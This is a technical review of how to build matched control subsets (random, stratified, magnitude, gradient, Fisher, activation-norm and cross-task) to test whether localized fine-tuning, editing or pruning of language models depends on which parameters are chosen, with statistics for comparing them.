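# Random, Magnitude and Gradient Parameter Subsets as Controls for Localized Interventions

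## What a localized intervention claims beyond changing fewer parameters

A localized intervention changes only the parts of a trained neural network that an earlier analysis identified as responsible for a certain behavior. Developers of language models use such interventions to teach a model a new task, correct a fact, or remove unwanted knowledge. These interventions usually come with two claims. The practical claim is that the change worked and did less damage elsewhere than changing the whole model would have done. The claim about the model is that the identified parts really were special. A good result supports the practical claim directly, but it supports the claim about the model only if changing another, equally large set of parts would have worked less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that many studies check a localization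 by editing the suggested place and seeing the behavior change, which leaves open whether an edit elsewhere would have done the same.

### The parts of a language model

Present-day language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Every layer adds something to each vector, and the model uses the last layer's result to compute a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next, while the model computes its activations afresh for each input. Many localization methods measure activations, but the update that follows changes weights, so using activations to choose which weights to change needs justification.

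Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions to a running sum, the residual stream:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Attn}(x_l) + \text{MLP}(x_l + \text{Attn}(x_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the sum as it enters layer $l$. Attn is the attention block, which contains several attention heads in parallel. Each head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant that token and each earlier one are, then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry of the intermediate result is called a neuron. Researchers often picture MLP blocks as memories, in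 which the first matrix matches a pattern and the second supplies the associated knowledge.

Heads and MLP blocks are common units of localization, but they differ greatly in size. *MechSparse* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) studies localized fine-tuning in Ministral-8B, which has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks, with 32 heads and one MLP block in each layer. By the dimensions listed in the paper, an MLP block holds about 151 million weights and a head holds between one and two million. Ten components can therefore contain fewer than twenty million weights if they are all heads, or about 1.5 billion if they are all MLP blocks.

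### Ways of changing a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Each step computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight moved. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the right answers, while in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and the procedure rewards the good ones. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation and can also harm abilities that the new examples don't exercise (catastrophic forgetting).

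*LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a variant that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension of 8, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 in total.

Knowledge editing aims to change single facts. ROME, an editing method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, calculates a small change to one matrix in one MLP block so that, for example, the model's output places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. A good edit also carries over to paraphrases of the prompt and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge in a forget set, such as hazardous biology, while preserving the model's performance on a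 retain set.

### How localization gives each part a score

Activation patching is the most direct method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. Then the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one component, such as the MLP block of a middle layer, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every component gives a ranking.

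The ranking depends on the pair of prompts. If the researcher had taken activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would have picked out the components that handle the language of the text and might have missed those that recall the city.

Ha Xuan and colleagues turn patching into a number as follows. They pair a clean input with a corrupted one, in which they have swapped an entity, and copy the clean activation of one component into the corrupted run. The score is the share of the lost log-probability of the right answer that this copy brings back:

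$$s_c = \text{mean of } \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{clean}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}} + 0.05}$$

Suppose the right answer has log-probability −0.2 in the clean run, −3.2 in the corrupted run and −1.7 after patching. Patching the component then recovers 1.5 of the 3.0 gap between the two runs. The score is 1.5 / (3.0 + 0.05), or about 0.49, where the small constant 0.05 keeps the score from becoming very large when the two runs barely differ.

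Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, shows which components are sufficient to restore a behavior. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, or noising, shows which are necessary to maintain it. If an output needs both A and B, denoising A alone misses it because the output still lacks B. If either is enough, noising A alone misses it because B still produces the output. Real models contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, so a localized subset may be incomplete even when the experimenter has made no mistake.

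Circuit discovery extends the idea from single components to the connections between them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, keep a connection if intervening on it changes the output by more than a set threshold, and call the remaining connections the task's circuit. Testing every connection is slow, so several methods estimate the effect from gradients.

Gradient attribution uses the same shortcut for components or individual weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to a weight $w$, then setting the weight to zero changes the output by roughly $-g \cdot w$. One backward pass gives this estimate for all weights. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and Zhang and colleagues advise confirming gradient rankings by actual intervention. Ranking weights or activations by magnitude is simpler still. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a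 first screening step, since a later layer may cancel a large activation.

### Locate, then update

Chen and colleagues define the locate-then-update procedure in two steps: find the components that matter for the task, then freeze all others and train. In practice there is a stage between the two, where the researcher sorts the scores, decides how many parameters to leave trainable (the budget) and writes the decision down as a mask, a list with a one for each parameter that may change and a zero for each that may not. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the updated model is

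$$\theta' = \theta + M \odot \Delta\theta$$

where $\theta$ stands for the old weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training proposes, and $M$ for the mask, which multiplies the change entry by entry. The training objective has a term for the target behavior and a second term, with an adjustable weight, for keeping the rest of the model's behavior as it was.

The pipeline of Ha Xuan and colleagues shows how many decisions the formula leaves open. They score every head and MLP block on up to 64 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, then attach LoRA matrices only to the highest-scoring ones, subject to a per-layer cap of 40 percent and a floor of 20 percent for component types. The budget is 0.25 percent in their main experiment. The cap and floor partly fix the distribution over the model before any scoring. Groups of four heads in this model share their key and value matrices, and the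 pipeline places LoRA on the shared projection if the selection includes any head of the group, so they train coarser units than they localized. Patch scoring also took about 1.7 GPU-hours per task, against about 11 seconds for a scan of weight magnitudes, so it is worthwhile only if it finds better places than a faster rule does.

### Three explanations for the same success

If a model learns a task at least as well with a localized update as with full fine-tuning, and forgets less, at least three things could explain the result.

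A localized intervention may work only because it changes fewer parameters. A model with 99 percent of its weights frozen has less room to drift from its starting point, so it keeps its old abilities, and it may also be easier to optimize. If this budget explanation is right, any mask of the same size would work.

Alternatively, the localized subset may have a favorable spread over layers and component types. For example, localization might select weights mostly from the MLP blocks of early and middle layers, which might be good places to train for many purposes. Any other weights in the same blocks would then work as well. If so, location matters only at the level of layers and component types, and trying a few layers would reveal this without any analysis of the behavior. Hase and colleagues give a reason to take this explanation seriously for knowledge editing, where the choice of layer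 accounted for nearly all the variation in success and the localization score for almost none.

The identity explanation is that these particular parameters matter beyond their number and spread. Only this explanation supports the claim that localization found something. Zhang and colleagues presuppose it when they write that the reliability of targeted training depends on correct localization, and that a subset that misses the mechanism may fail to produce the intended behavior or push it into other parts of the model.

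Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They compared training all parameters, training 800 components selected by circuit discovery, and training 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP components. Training the circuit components clearly beat full training but had no substantial advantage over training the random ones. Without the random control, the result would have looked like a success for localization. With it, the experiment doesn't support the explanation that the gain depends on which specific components are trained, at least for this task and budget. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from training fewer parameters, but part of it could also come from the attention-to-MLP ratio, which the random subset shared with the circuit. Testing this would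 require another random subset with a different ratio.

A localized subset can beat such a control even if the circuit analysis behind it was unnecessary. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) holds the number of trainable LoRA entries fixed and varies only which entries are trained, so differences in the results can't come from the number of entries. The entries that do best in such a test might be those with the largest gradients. In that case the choice of parameters matters, but a calculation of a few seconds finds them, and the circuit analysis adds nothing to the update.

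### What the model uses and where an update works

Researchers call a component "important" in two senses. The model's present output may depend on it, which patching and removal can test, or it may be a good place to make a change, which only an update can test. Locate-then-update assumes that the same components are important in both senses. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, makes this assumption by using the same circuit scores for pruning, selective fine-tuning and knowledge editing, although pruning should target components the model can do without, and fine-tuning those where it can learn.

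Hase and colleagues give the clearest argument for distinguishing the senses. They used causal tracing, a form of patching in which the researcher adds noise to the name of a subject, then restores one clean activation and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. This locates where the model carries a fact while it processes the prompt, but it was a poor guide to the layer in which an edit would succeed. They suggest that information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation, which is that swapping layers in a transformer damages it badly, so where information enters the stream should matter. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

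Training also changes the mechanism while the mask stays fixed. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits through fine-tuning and argue that a task may end up using components that were frozen on the basis of the initial localization. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) likewise notes that fine-tuning can make an earlier localization outdated. If so, a localization may be accurate for the model before training and still give the wrong mask.

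Gradient scores are closer to the second sense of "important". In the setup of Sehanobish and Lovering, $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before, and the gradient of each entry of $B$ measures how much changing that entry would lower the training loss. The scores therefore give information about updating, but only about its first steps. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), on steering models toward a chosen language, makes a similar distinction for changes to activations. A signal for the language may exist in many layers, but the effect of editing one of them on the output depends on how strongly the later layers pass the edit on.

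The choice of loss also affects which components appear important. Ha Xuan and colleagues asked their model to extract names from Swahili text and return them in a strict format. Their patching used swapped entities, so it scored components by their effect on the content of the answer, but their success metric also rewarded correctly placed brackets and labels. They conclude that importance is relative to the metric, and that there may be no fact about which components are important until a metric is specified.

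A localized subset may therefore correctly describe what the model uses even if it trains no better than a random one. If it trains well, that is weak evidence that it does so until someone has tried alternative subsets.

Comparing a localized update with full fine-tuning cannot show whether its effect depends on how many parameters change, how they are spread across the network, or which ones they are, because the two updates differ in all three. A random subset of equal size controls for the number of parameters, and one that matches the localized update's count in each layer and component type also controls for their spread. Subsets with the largest weights, gradients or activations test whether a simple rule would have found equally good parameters.

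## How matched controls are built and what each one rules out

Each matched control follows a rule for choosing $k$ of a model's $d$ parameters without the localization analysis. The rules use different information, so a localized subset that beats one control may still lose to another, and beating each control rules out a different explanation. The table uses a toy model with eight weights to show how much the rules' choices can differ. In it, $w$ is the weight, $g$ is the mean loss gradient for that weight over the task's training examples, and the last column gives the absolute value of their product. Weights 1 to 4 belong to an attention head, and weights 5 to 8 belong to an MLP block in the same layer. Each rule chooses $k = 2$ weights.

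| Weight | $w$ | $g$ | Size of $w \times g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 5 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

### Random subsets

A uniform random subset gives every mask with $k$ ones the same probability:

$$P(M) = \binom{d}{k}^{-1}$$

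A uniform random control draws $k$ of the $d$ parameters, so each is trainable with probability $k/d$. In the toy model, there are 28 possible pairs, and each weight has a one-in-four chance of selection. Sehanobish and Lovering draw their random subsets this way from the $B$ entries of all layers together. If a localized subset beats uniform random ones, the budget alone can't explain its result. The layers or component types in which the subset lies might still explain it, because a uniform draw doesn't control for either.

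A uniform random draw also selects different parts of a network depending on whether it samples components or weights. Ministral-8B has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks, so a draw over components selects a head 97 percent of the time. A draw over the individual weights of those same components selects one in an MLP block roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time, because MLP blocks are much larger than heads. Two studies that both report a random baseline could therefore have trained quite different parts of the network.

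A stratified random subset avoids this. The researcher divides the model into strata, one for each combination of layer and component type, counts the localized parameters $k_s$ in each stratum, and draws the same number from the $n_s$ available there:

$$P(M) = \prod_s \binom{n_s}{k_s}^{-1}, \qquad \sum_s k_s = k$$

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of layer matching for heads. If the localized set contains two heads from layer 10, one from layer 15 and one from layer 19, the control takes two random heads from layer 10, one from layer 15 and one from layer 19. If the localized set outperforms such controls, its layer profile and head-to-MLP ratio can't fully explain the result. The localized parameters could still do better than others in the same layers for another reason, such as having larger weights.

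A looser match can change the conclusion drawn from a control. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) adds a bias to the attention of a hundred heads in audio language models so that the model describes a chosen speaker in a recording. Some of its random head sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the located set, while others only come from the same range of layers. On one model, Ultravox, both range-matched sets steered better than eight of the ten layer-matched sets.

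Das leaves the located heads out of the pool for most random draws, so that a control can't include any of the heads under test. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) do the same in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which studies heads that attend to the relevant region of an image. This is harmless at small budgets, but at large ones the control becomes the complement of the localized subset. If the localized subset were weights 2 and 4 of the toy model, a stratified draw without them could only return weights 1 and 3, so there would be no spread of random results to compare with.

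### Subsets chosen from weights, gradients or activations

The magnitude subset takes the parameters with the largest $|w_i|$, here weights 1 and 5. Overwriting the output of a component with large weights can change the model's output a lot whatever the task, so localization might find little more than large weights. Beating this control rules that out. But the magnitude ranking uses no task data, so a localized subset may win only because its selection used some, and another rule with the same data might have done equally well.

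The smallest weights, 7 and 4 here, can be a harder control to beat than the largest. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, trained small sets of individual weights in two Llama models on arithmetic problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training the smallest weights gave 59.3 percent accuracy and training random weights gave 54.1 percent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.0 and 77.8 percent. These are single runs, and the second gap could easily be noise. Ilin and colleagues suggest that the pretrained computation depends on large weights, so changing them is risky, while small weights can change more freely and tolerate a higher learning rate. A study that tests only the largest weights may therefore have used the weaker of the two magnitude controls.

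When the unit is a whole component, the researcher must also decide how to combine its weights into one score. A sum would rank nearly every MLP block above every head just because MLP blocks have more weights, a problem that an average avoids.

Gradient subsets use the task's own loss. For $N$ examples with gradients $g_{n,i}$, the absolute mean gradient of parameter $i$ is

$$\hat S_i = \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i} \right|$$

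In the toy model, the gradient control selects weights 4 and 2. Its score takes little data to estimate. Sehanobish and Lovering found that ten examples recover over 90 percent of the 10,000 entries that a hundred examples select. A localized subset that beats this control is better than the weights where the loss falls fastest at the start of training, but a gradient score computed later in training might select weights that do as well.

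A gradient subset is not always a stronger control than a random one, so a localized subset that outperforms the gradient subset may still not outperform the random one. In the experiments of Ilin and colleagues, the weights with the largest gradients reached 45.8 percent in the smaller model, well below the random weights, and 76.3 percent in the larger model, slightly below the random weights.

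The Fisher score averages the squares instead:

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2$$

The two scores differ when gradients change sign between examples, because a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. Suppose the task has two examples, and weight 1 has a gradient of +0.80 on one and −0.78 on the other. Its mean is 0.01, as in the table, but its mean square is 0.62. If the other weights have the same gradient on both examples, the next highest mean square is 0.36, for weight 4, so the Fisher score selects weights 1 and 4. Training weight 1 would accomplish little, since the two examples push it in opposite directions.

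Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, introduced the Fisher score for choosing which parameters to train. They justify it by output sensitivity: when a small change $\delta$ to the parameters shifts the model's output distribution, the shift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is proportional to $\delta^T F \delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For $d$ parameters the full matrix has $d^2$ entries, so they keep only the diagonal, which gives one number per parameter. Strictly, the gradients should be those of the log-probability of answers sampled from the model itself. The empirical Fisher uses the correct answers from the training set instead, which is faster, and the two performed similarly in their experiments. A localized subset that beats the Fisher subset is better than the parameters to which the output is most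 sensitive. Because sensitivity ignores direction, this result does not show that the localized subset would also beat one chosen by absolute mean gradient.

Weight times gradient, $|w_i g_i|$, is the gradient-attribution estimate from the previous section, applied to the loss. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing which weights to update in unlearning, treats a more general case. Multiplying weight $i$ by $1 + \mu$ changes the loss by about $\mu w_i g_i$, and setting $\mu = -1$ removes the weight. In the toy model this score selects weights 3 and 2, although neither the magnitude nor the gradient ranking selected weight 3. If a localized subset beats this control, the localization has done more than reproduce a quick estimate of what the model currently depends on, though a slower, exact removal test might still have matched it.

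The score also underrates near-zero weights that training would change substantially. Weight 7 has a gradient of 0.4 but ranks second to last because its current value is nearly zero. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so the score can't rank its entries at initialization.

An activation-norm subset takes the components with the largest average activation on task prompts:

$$A_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert a_c(x_n) \rVert$$

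Here $a_c(x_n)$ is the output of component $c$ on prompt $x_n$. Ha Xuan and colleagues compute it from 64 prompts in about 19 seconds. A version for single weights, from the pruning method Wanda, multiplies the weight's absolute value by the norm of the input it receives. Ilin and colleagues give an exact justification. If a layer computes $Y = WX$, setting $W_{kq}$ to zero removes $W_{kq}X_q$ from row $k$ of the output and changes nothing else, so the squared change is $W_{kq}^2 \lVert X_q \rVert^2$.

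Outperforming an activation-norm control shows that the localized subset is better than the parts that are most active on the task's text. Some highly active parts do the same thing on every input, as Das illustrates with attention. Das ranks heads by how much attention they place on the segment of the recording that the question concerns, and separately by the share of their audio attention that changes with the question. The two rankings shared 69 of their top 100 heads in one audio model, 37 in another and 4 in the third.

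Random and magnitude subsets use no task data, whereas activation norm, Fisher scores and patching do. Ha Xuan and colleagues point out that activation norm may benefit merely from exposure to the output format, and that computing it without task prompts would isolate this effect. If a localized subset beats only random and magnitude controls, its advantage may also come from exposure to the output format.

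### Subsets localized for another task

None of these rules tests whether a localization is specific to the behavior. To test that, a researcher can run the same localization method on another task, take the $k$ highest-scoring parameters, and train those on the original task. If the method returns components that matter for almost any text, such as those that handle grammar, the other task's subset would contain them too. If the original subset still performs better, its advantage depends on something about the original task. This comparison does not show whether a quick gradient scan on the same data would have found the same advantage.

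The task used to localize the control subset should be similar in format to the original task and different in content, but not so similar that the two subsets coincide. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much their top hundred heads changed with the discovery procedure. Two random halves of the same data gave 96 to 99 heads in common. The median overlap was 84 heads with a different collection of images and 55 with a different type of question. A control localized by changing only the images would therefore share most of its heads with the subset under test, and we could conclude little if the two performed equally well.

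A subset from a related task can also show that the original label was too narrow. Das ranked heads in text-only language models on a written version of the speaker task, then used the top hundred in the audio models. Those heads redirected the description to the chosen speaker in 95.0, 85.0 and 80.8 percent of trials in the three models, compared with 12.5, 45.0 and 15.0 percent for one random set per model. The heads that track speakers are therefore not arbitrary, but they aren't specific to audio. Das also tested whether the heads shared by the audio and text rankings were the important ones, by drawing random subsets of the same size from the located hundred. These recovered most of the effect too, so there is no reason to single out the shared heads.

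### What to match besides the count

Controls with the same number of components can have different numbers of trainable parameters. Where heads share key and value matrices in groups of four, training four heads from one group makes one shared pair of matrices trainable, while training four heads from different groups makes four pairs trainable. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how vision-language models compare two images, had this problem with control heads that attend to the first image as strongly as the located heads. The control heads could come from any layer and were spread over more groups, so every such control had more trainable parameters than its reference. In one comparison, these control heads closed about 40 percent of the gap between the random heads and the located heads. That gain could come from what the heads attend to or from the extra parameters.

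A stratified draw matches the localized subset's layer profile and head-to-MLP ratio. The pruning studies in the next section show how much the layer profile alone can achieve. Magnitude, gradient and activation subsets usually have a different layer profile from the localized subset. In Ha Xuan and colleagues' experiments, 65 percent of the components selected by activation norm were in the last third of the layers, against 46 percent for patching and 37 percent for both random and magnitude selection. Comparing patching with activation norm is therefore partly a comparison between middle and late layers. To remove that difference, a researcher can apply each ranking within each stratum, taking the top $k_s$ there instead of the top $k$ overall. Running both versions makes sense, since the global one represents what a practitioner would do.

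Subsets can also differ in weight norm, $\lVert M \odot \theta \rVert$. In the toy model, the magnitude subset has a norm of 1.14 and the gradient subset a norm of 0.11. The same step changes small weights much more relative to their original values. For example, a step of 0.01 changes weight 1 by about one percent and weight 7 by half.

The size of the update, $\lVert M \odot \Delta\theta \rVert$, can also differ between subsets. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the gradient subset by 0.078 and the magnitude subset by 0.005, about fifteen times less. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step by its recent gradients, even out the first steps, but parameters whose gradients keep changing sign still end up closer to where they began. If a localized subset performs better and has also moved much further, the distance might explain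 the improvement. For this reason, studies of edits and steering often match the norm or the displacement, as a later section describes.

The fullest matching uses many measured properties at once. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, study attention heads that copy a repeated name early in a model's training. For each selected head they measured six features: how much it attends to each of three positions in the sentence, the size of its output, how strongly that output favors the repeated name, and how far its signal depends on which name it reads. They standardized the features within each layer and chose control heads from the same layer by the distance

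$$D(h,h') = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} \left(z_f(h) - z_f(h')\right)^2}$$

where $z_f$ is the standardized value of feature $f$. Such controls exclude the possibility that any heads that attend to names and write strongly would have had the same effect. This approach has a limit. If the features include the very property that makes the localized subset work, the controls will work too, and a tie would be evidence for the proposed mechanism and no longer against it.

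The learning rate needs separate tuning for each type of mask. In both models, Ilin and colleagues settled on a rate of 0.0001 for the largest-gradient weights and 0.001 for random weights and for the smallest weights. Had they used 0.0001 everywhere, the random weights would probably have learned too little, making the gradient subset look better than it was. They also trained each method for one and for three epochs (passes through the data) and reported whichever run had the higher benchmark average, which inflates all the scores a little. A fair procedure tries the same number of settings for every selection rule and chooses among them on data not used in the final comparison. For random masks, it is enough to tune on a few draws and keep those settings for the rest.

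Tuning each mask separately makes it hard to match update sizes, because masks with different learning rates usually move the weights different distances. Someone choosing a training method wants to know how well each mask performs at its best, so each mask should have its own settings. A claim that a location holds a mechanism should also be supported by showing that the location's advantage remains when all masks move the weights the same distance.

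### Target gain and retained ability

A comparison needs to measure both the gain on the target task and the damage elsewhere, because a mask that changes almost nothing preserves the model's other abilities, and a mask that overwrites the model may score best on the target. Suppose a localized subset gains 12 points on the target and loses 1 on general abilities, while a random subset gains 14 and loses 4. These results alone don't show which subset is better. To compare them, researchers can lower the learning rate or the number of steps for the random subset until it also gains 12. If it then loses 1 point, the localized subset had no advantage, and the original difference came from how far each mask was trained.

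Unlearning studies face the same problem. Jia and colleagues restricted unlearning to the weights that Wanda would keep when pruning. As they updated a smaller share of the weights, forgetting got sharply worse, with a clear trade-off between forgetting and the model's general usefulness. Comparing masks on retained ability alone would have favored those that unlearned least. Plotting a curve of gain against retained ability for each mask avoids having to choose a single operating point.

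### Random draws and training seeds

Random subsets can produce very different results. In Das's experiments, five layer-matched random sets differed by 64 percentage points in steering accuracy on one model and by 2.5 on another. Kadir and Sonntag used a steering score based on the difference between two probabilities. Single layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, while none of their twelve located sets scored above 0.18. A researcher who used only one random set could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on the draw.

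*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single random draw can mislead. One control removed random heads from the model Pythia 1B, matching the number of located heads in each layer, and the measured outcome was 36.05 percent against a baseline of 4.05 percent. Eight further draws averaged 8.02 percent with a maximum of 28.30 percent, so the original was the most extreme of the nine. In another model, OLMo 1B, the draws all lay within about one percentage point, so a single draw would have been enough, but it takes several draws to know which case applies.

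With $m$ random draws, a simple rank test gives a p-value. If the identity of the parameters made no difference, the localized subset would behave like one more random draw. Each of the $m + 1$ subsets would then be equally likely to come out on top, so the localized one would win by luck with probability $1/(m+1)$. In general, if $b$ random subsets do at least as well as the localized one,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

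The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three draws, 0.17 with five, 0.05 with 19 and 0.005 with 200. A study that makes several comparisons needs more draws. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve located sets and corrected for the number of tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve. With 20 draws, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.57, so they used 250 draws for their two strongest sets, which lowered that minimum to 0.048.

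The p-value shows how rarely a random subset does as well as the selected one, and a study should also report the size of the gap between them. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of their selected heads in two models and compared the effect with 200 matched control sets in each. The p-value was 0.005 in both models, but the selected heads had an effect of +1.092 against +0.056 for the best control in one model, and +0.319 against +0.316 in the other. On a stricter measure in the second model, two control sets did at least as well as the selected heads, giving a p-value of 0.015.

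Training seeds are a separate source of variation. A training seed fixes the order of the examples and other random choices during training, while a mask draw fixes which parameters are trainable. Averaging over training seeds does not make up for having drawn only one mask. If $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between masks and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance between training runs, the average of $m$ masks with $s$ runs each has variance

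$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{ms}$$

If the variance between masks and the variance between runs are both 1, the average of twenty runs with a single random mask has variance 1.05, while the average of one run with each of twenty masks has variance 0.10 for the same amount of computation. For the rank test, the localized subset should have as many training runs as each random subset. If it has three and each random subset has one, the test compares an average with single runs, which vary more and are more likely to produce an extreme score in either direction.

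Training noise alone can be as large as the differences a study is trying to measure. The magnitude ranking in Ha Xuan and colleagues depends only on the frozen weights, so its mask presumably stayed the same over their three seeds. Its score still varied with a standard deviation of 0.057 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.034 for random subsets. They computed confidence intervals by resampling 600 test predictions, and warn that such intervals can understate the variation between seeds. These intervals show how the result would change with other test examples, given the study's masks and training runs.

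Many random draws are feasible when the intervention is quick, as with removing or steering heads, but each random mask in a fine-tuning study requires a training run. At the 10 to 15 minutes per run that Ha Xuan and colleagues report, 19 masks take between three and five GPU-hours and 200 take 33 to 50. The time for 19 masks is reasonable next to the 1.7 GPU-hours they used for patching. For much larger models, even 19 runs may be impractical, and a study should then report every individual result and not claim significance.

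### How much two masks overlap by chance

Studies often report how far a localized subset overlaps with a control, usually as intersection over union: the number of parameters in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The figure means nothing without the value expected by chance. Take two independent random masks that each contain a share $r$ of the parameters. A given parameter lies in both with probability $r^2$ and in at least one with probability $2r - r^2$. The expected overlap is therefore approximately

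$$\frac{r^2}{2r - r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

Two masks that each cover half the model overlap by a third. The overlap falls to about 5 percent when each mask covers a tenth of the model, and to about 0.1 percent when each covers 0.25 percent. The formula divides one average by another, so it is exact only in the limit of many parameters. For the toy model, with $r = 0.25$, it gives 0.14, while the actual average over all pairs of masks is 0.18.

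The overlaps reported by Ha Xuan and colleagues show why density matters. Their localized and random masks had an overlap of 0.051 among heads and 0.344 among MLP blocks, but two random masks that each contained about half of the MLP blocks would overlap just as much as the second figure. The localized mask's overlap with the activation-norm mask was 0.778 for MLP blocks and 0.160 for heads. Training with these two masks mostly updated the same blocks but different heads, so any difference in their results probably came from the heads. Repeating a simpler version of the patching analysis with another seed gave an overlap of 0.967 for MLP blocks and 0.560 for heads. Even the same method therefore doesn't closely reproduce its own selection of heads, and no other selector could be expected to match it better.

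Two masks share more units by chance when both concentrate in the same layers. If each mask takes $k_s$ of the $n_s$ units in layer $s$ at random, the expected overlap is $\sum_s k_s^2/n_s$. Two sets of 100 heads drawn uniformly from a model with 1,024 heads would share about 10 by chance. If both sets take ten heads from each of the same ten layers, with 32 heads per layer, they would share about 31. Das made this correction when comparing heads located on audio with heads located on text. The sets shared between 66 and 74 of 100 heads, while the layer-matched chance values were between 19.5 and 24.5, at least twice what the uniform calculation gives.

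### Five criteria for judging a study

Positive claims need these controls most. If a localized subset merely ties with uniform random subsets, the lack of a magnitude control does not weaken the conclusion that localization brought no benefit, although too few draws or a badly tuned localized mask might. A study that claims the located parameters are special should allow a yes to each of these questions:

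1. Do the localized subset and every control leave the same number of parameters trainable, counted after any sharing of matrices between heads?
2. Does at least one control have the same number of parameters as the localized subset in each layer and component type?
3. Are there several random draws, with as many training runs for each as for the localized subset?
4. Do the controls include a magnitude subset and a gradient subset?
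5. Did the researchers tune the learning rate and training length separately for each kind of mask, with the same number of tries for each?

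## What masks achieve without localization: pruning and random-subset training

Researchers working on pruning were the first to ask whether carefully chosen weights do better than random ones. Pruning sets some of a neural network's weights to zero so that the network takes less computation to run. A pruning mask marks the weights that the network keeps, whereas the masks in the previous sections mark the weights that training may change. The same controls apply to both, and in 2020 two groups showed how much the answer depends on whether the random mask matches the chosen one layer by layer.

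### Pruning rules that only set layer proportions

Some pruning rules remove weights before training, while the weights still have their random initial values. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient and removes the lowest-scoring weights. GraSP uses second derivatives to keep the weights that, in theory, help gradients flow. SynFlow scores each weight by the strength of the paths that run through it. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these rules and magnitude pruning with uniform random pruning on four image classifiers. The rules generally beat random pruning. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59 percent of the weights without loss of accuracy, while random pruning could remove only 20 percent. On ResNet-18, the figures were 89.3 percent for SNIP and 20 percent for random pruning.

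Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept as many weights as before but in random positions. The shuffled mask is the stratified random control of the previous section. None of the rules lost accuracy, and SynFlow gained some on two of the networks when very few weights remained. So the rules had beaten uniform random pruning only because they kept a better proportion of weights in each layer.

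Magnitude pruning across a whole network determines the share of weights that each layer keeps. Standard initialization draws each layer's weights with a different variance, so low-variance layers lose a larger share. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning removed the same share of each layer and did no better than random pruning. A magnitude subset in a fine-tuning study may likewise favor some layers only because their weights are larger.

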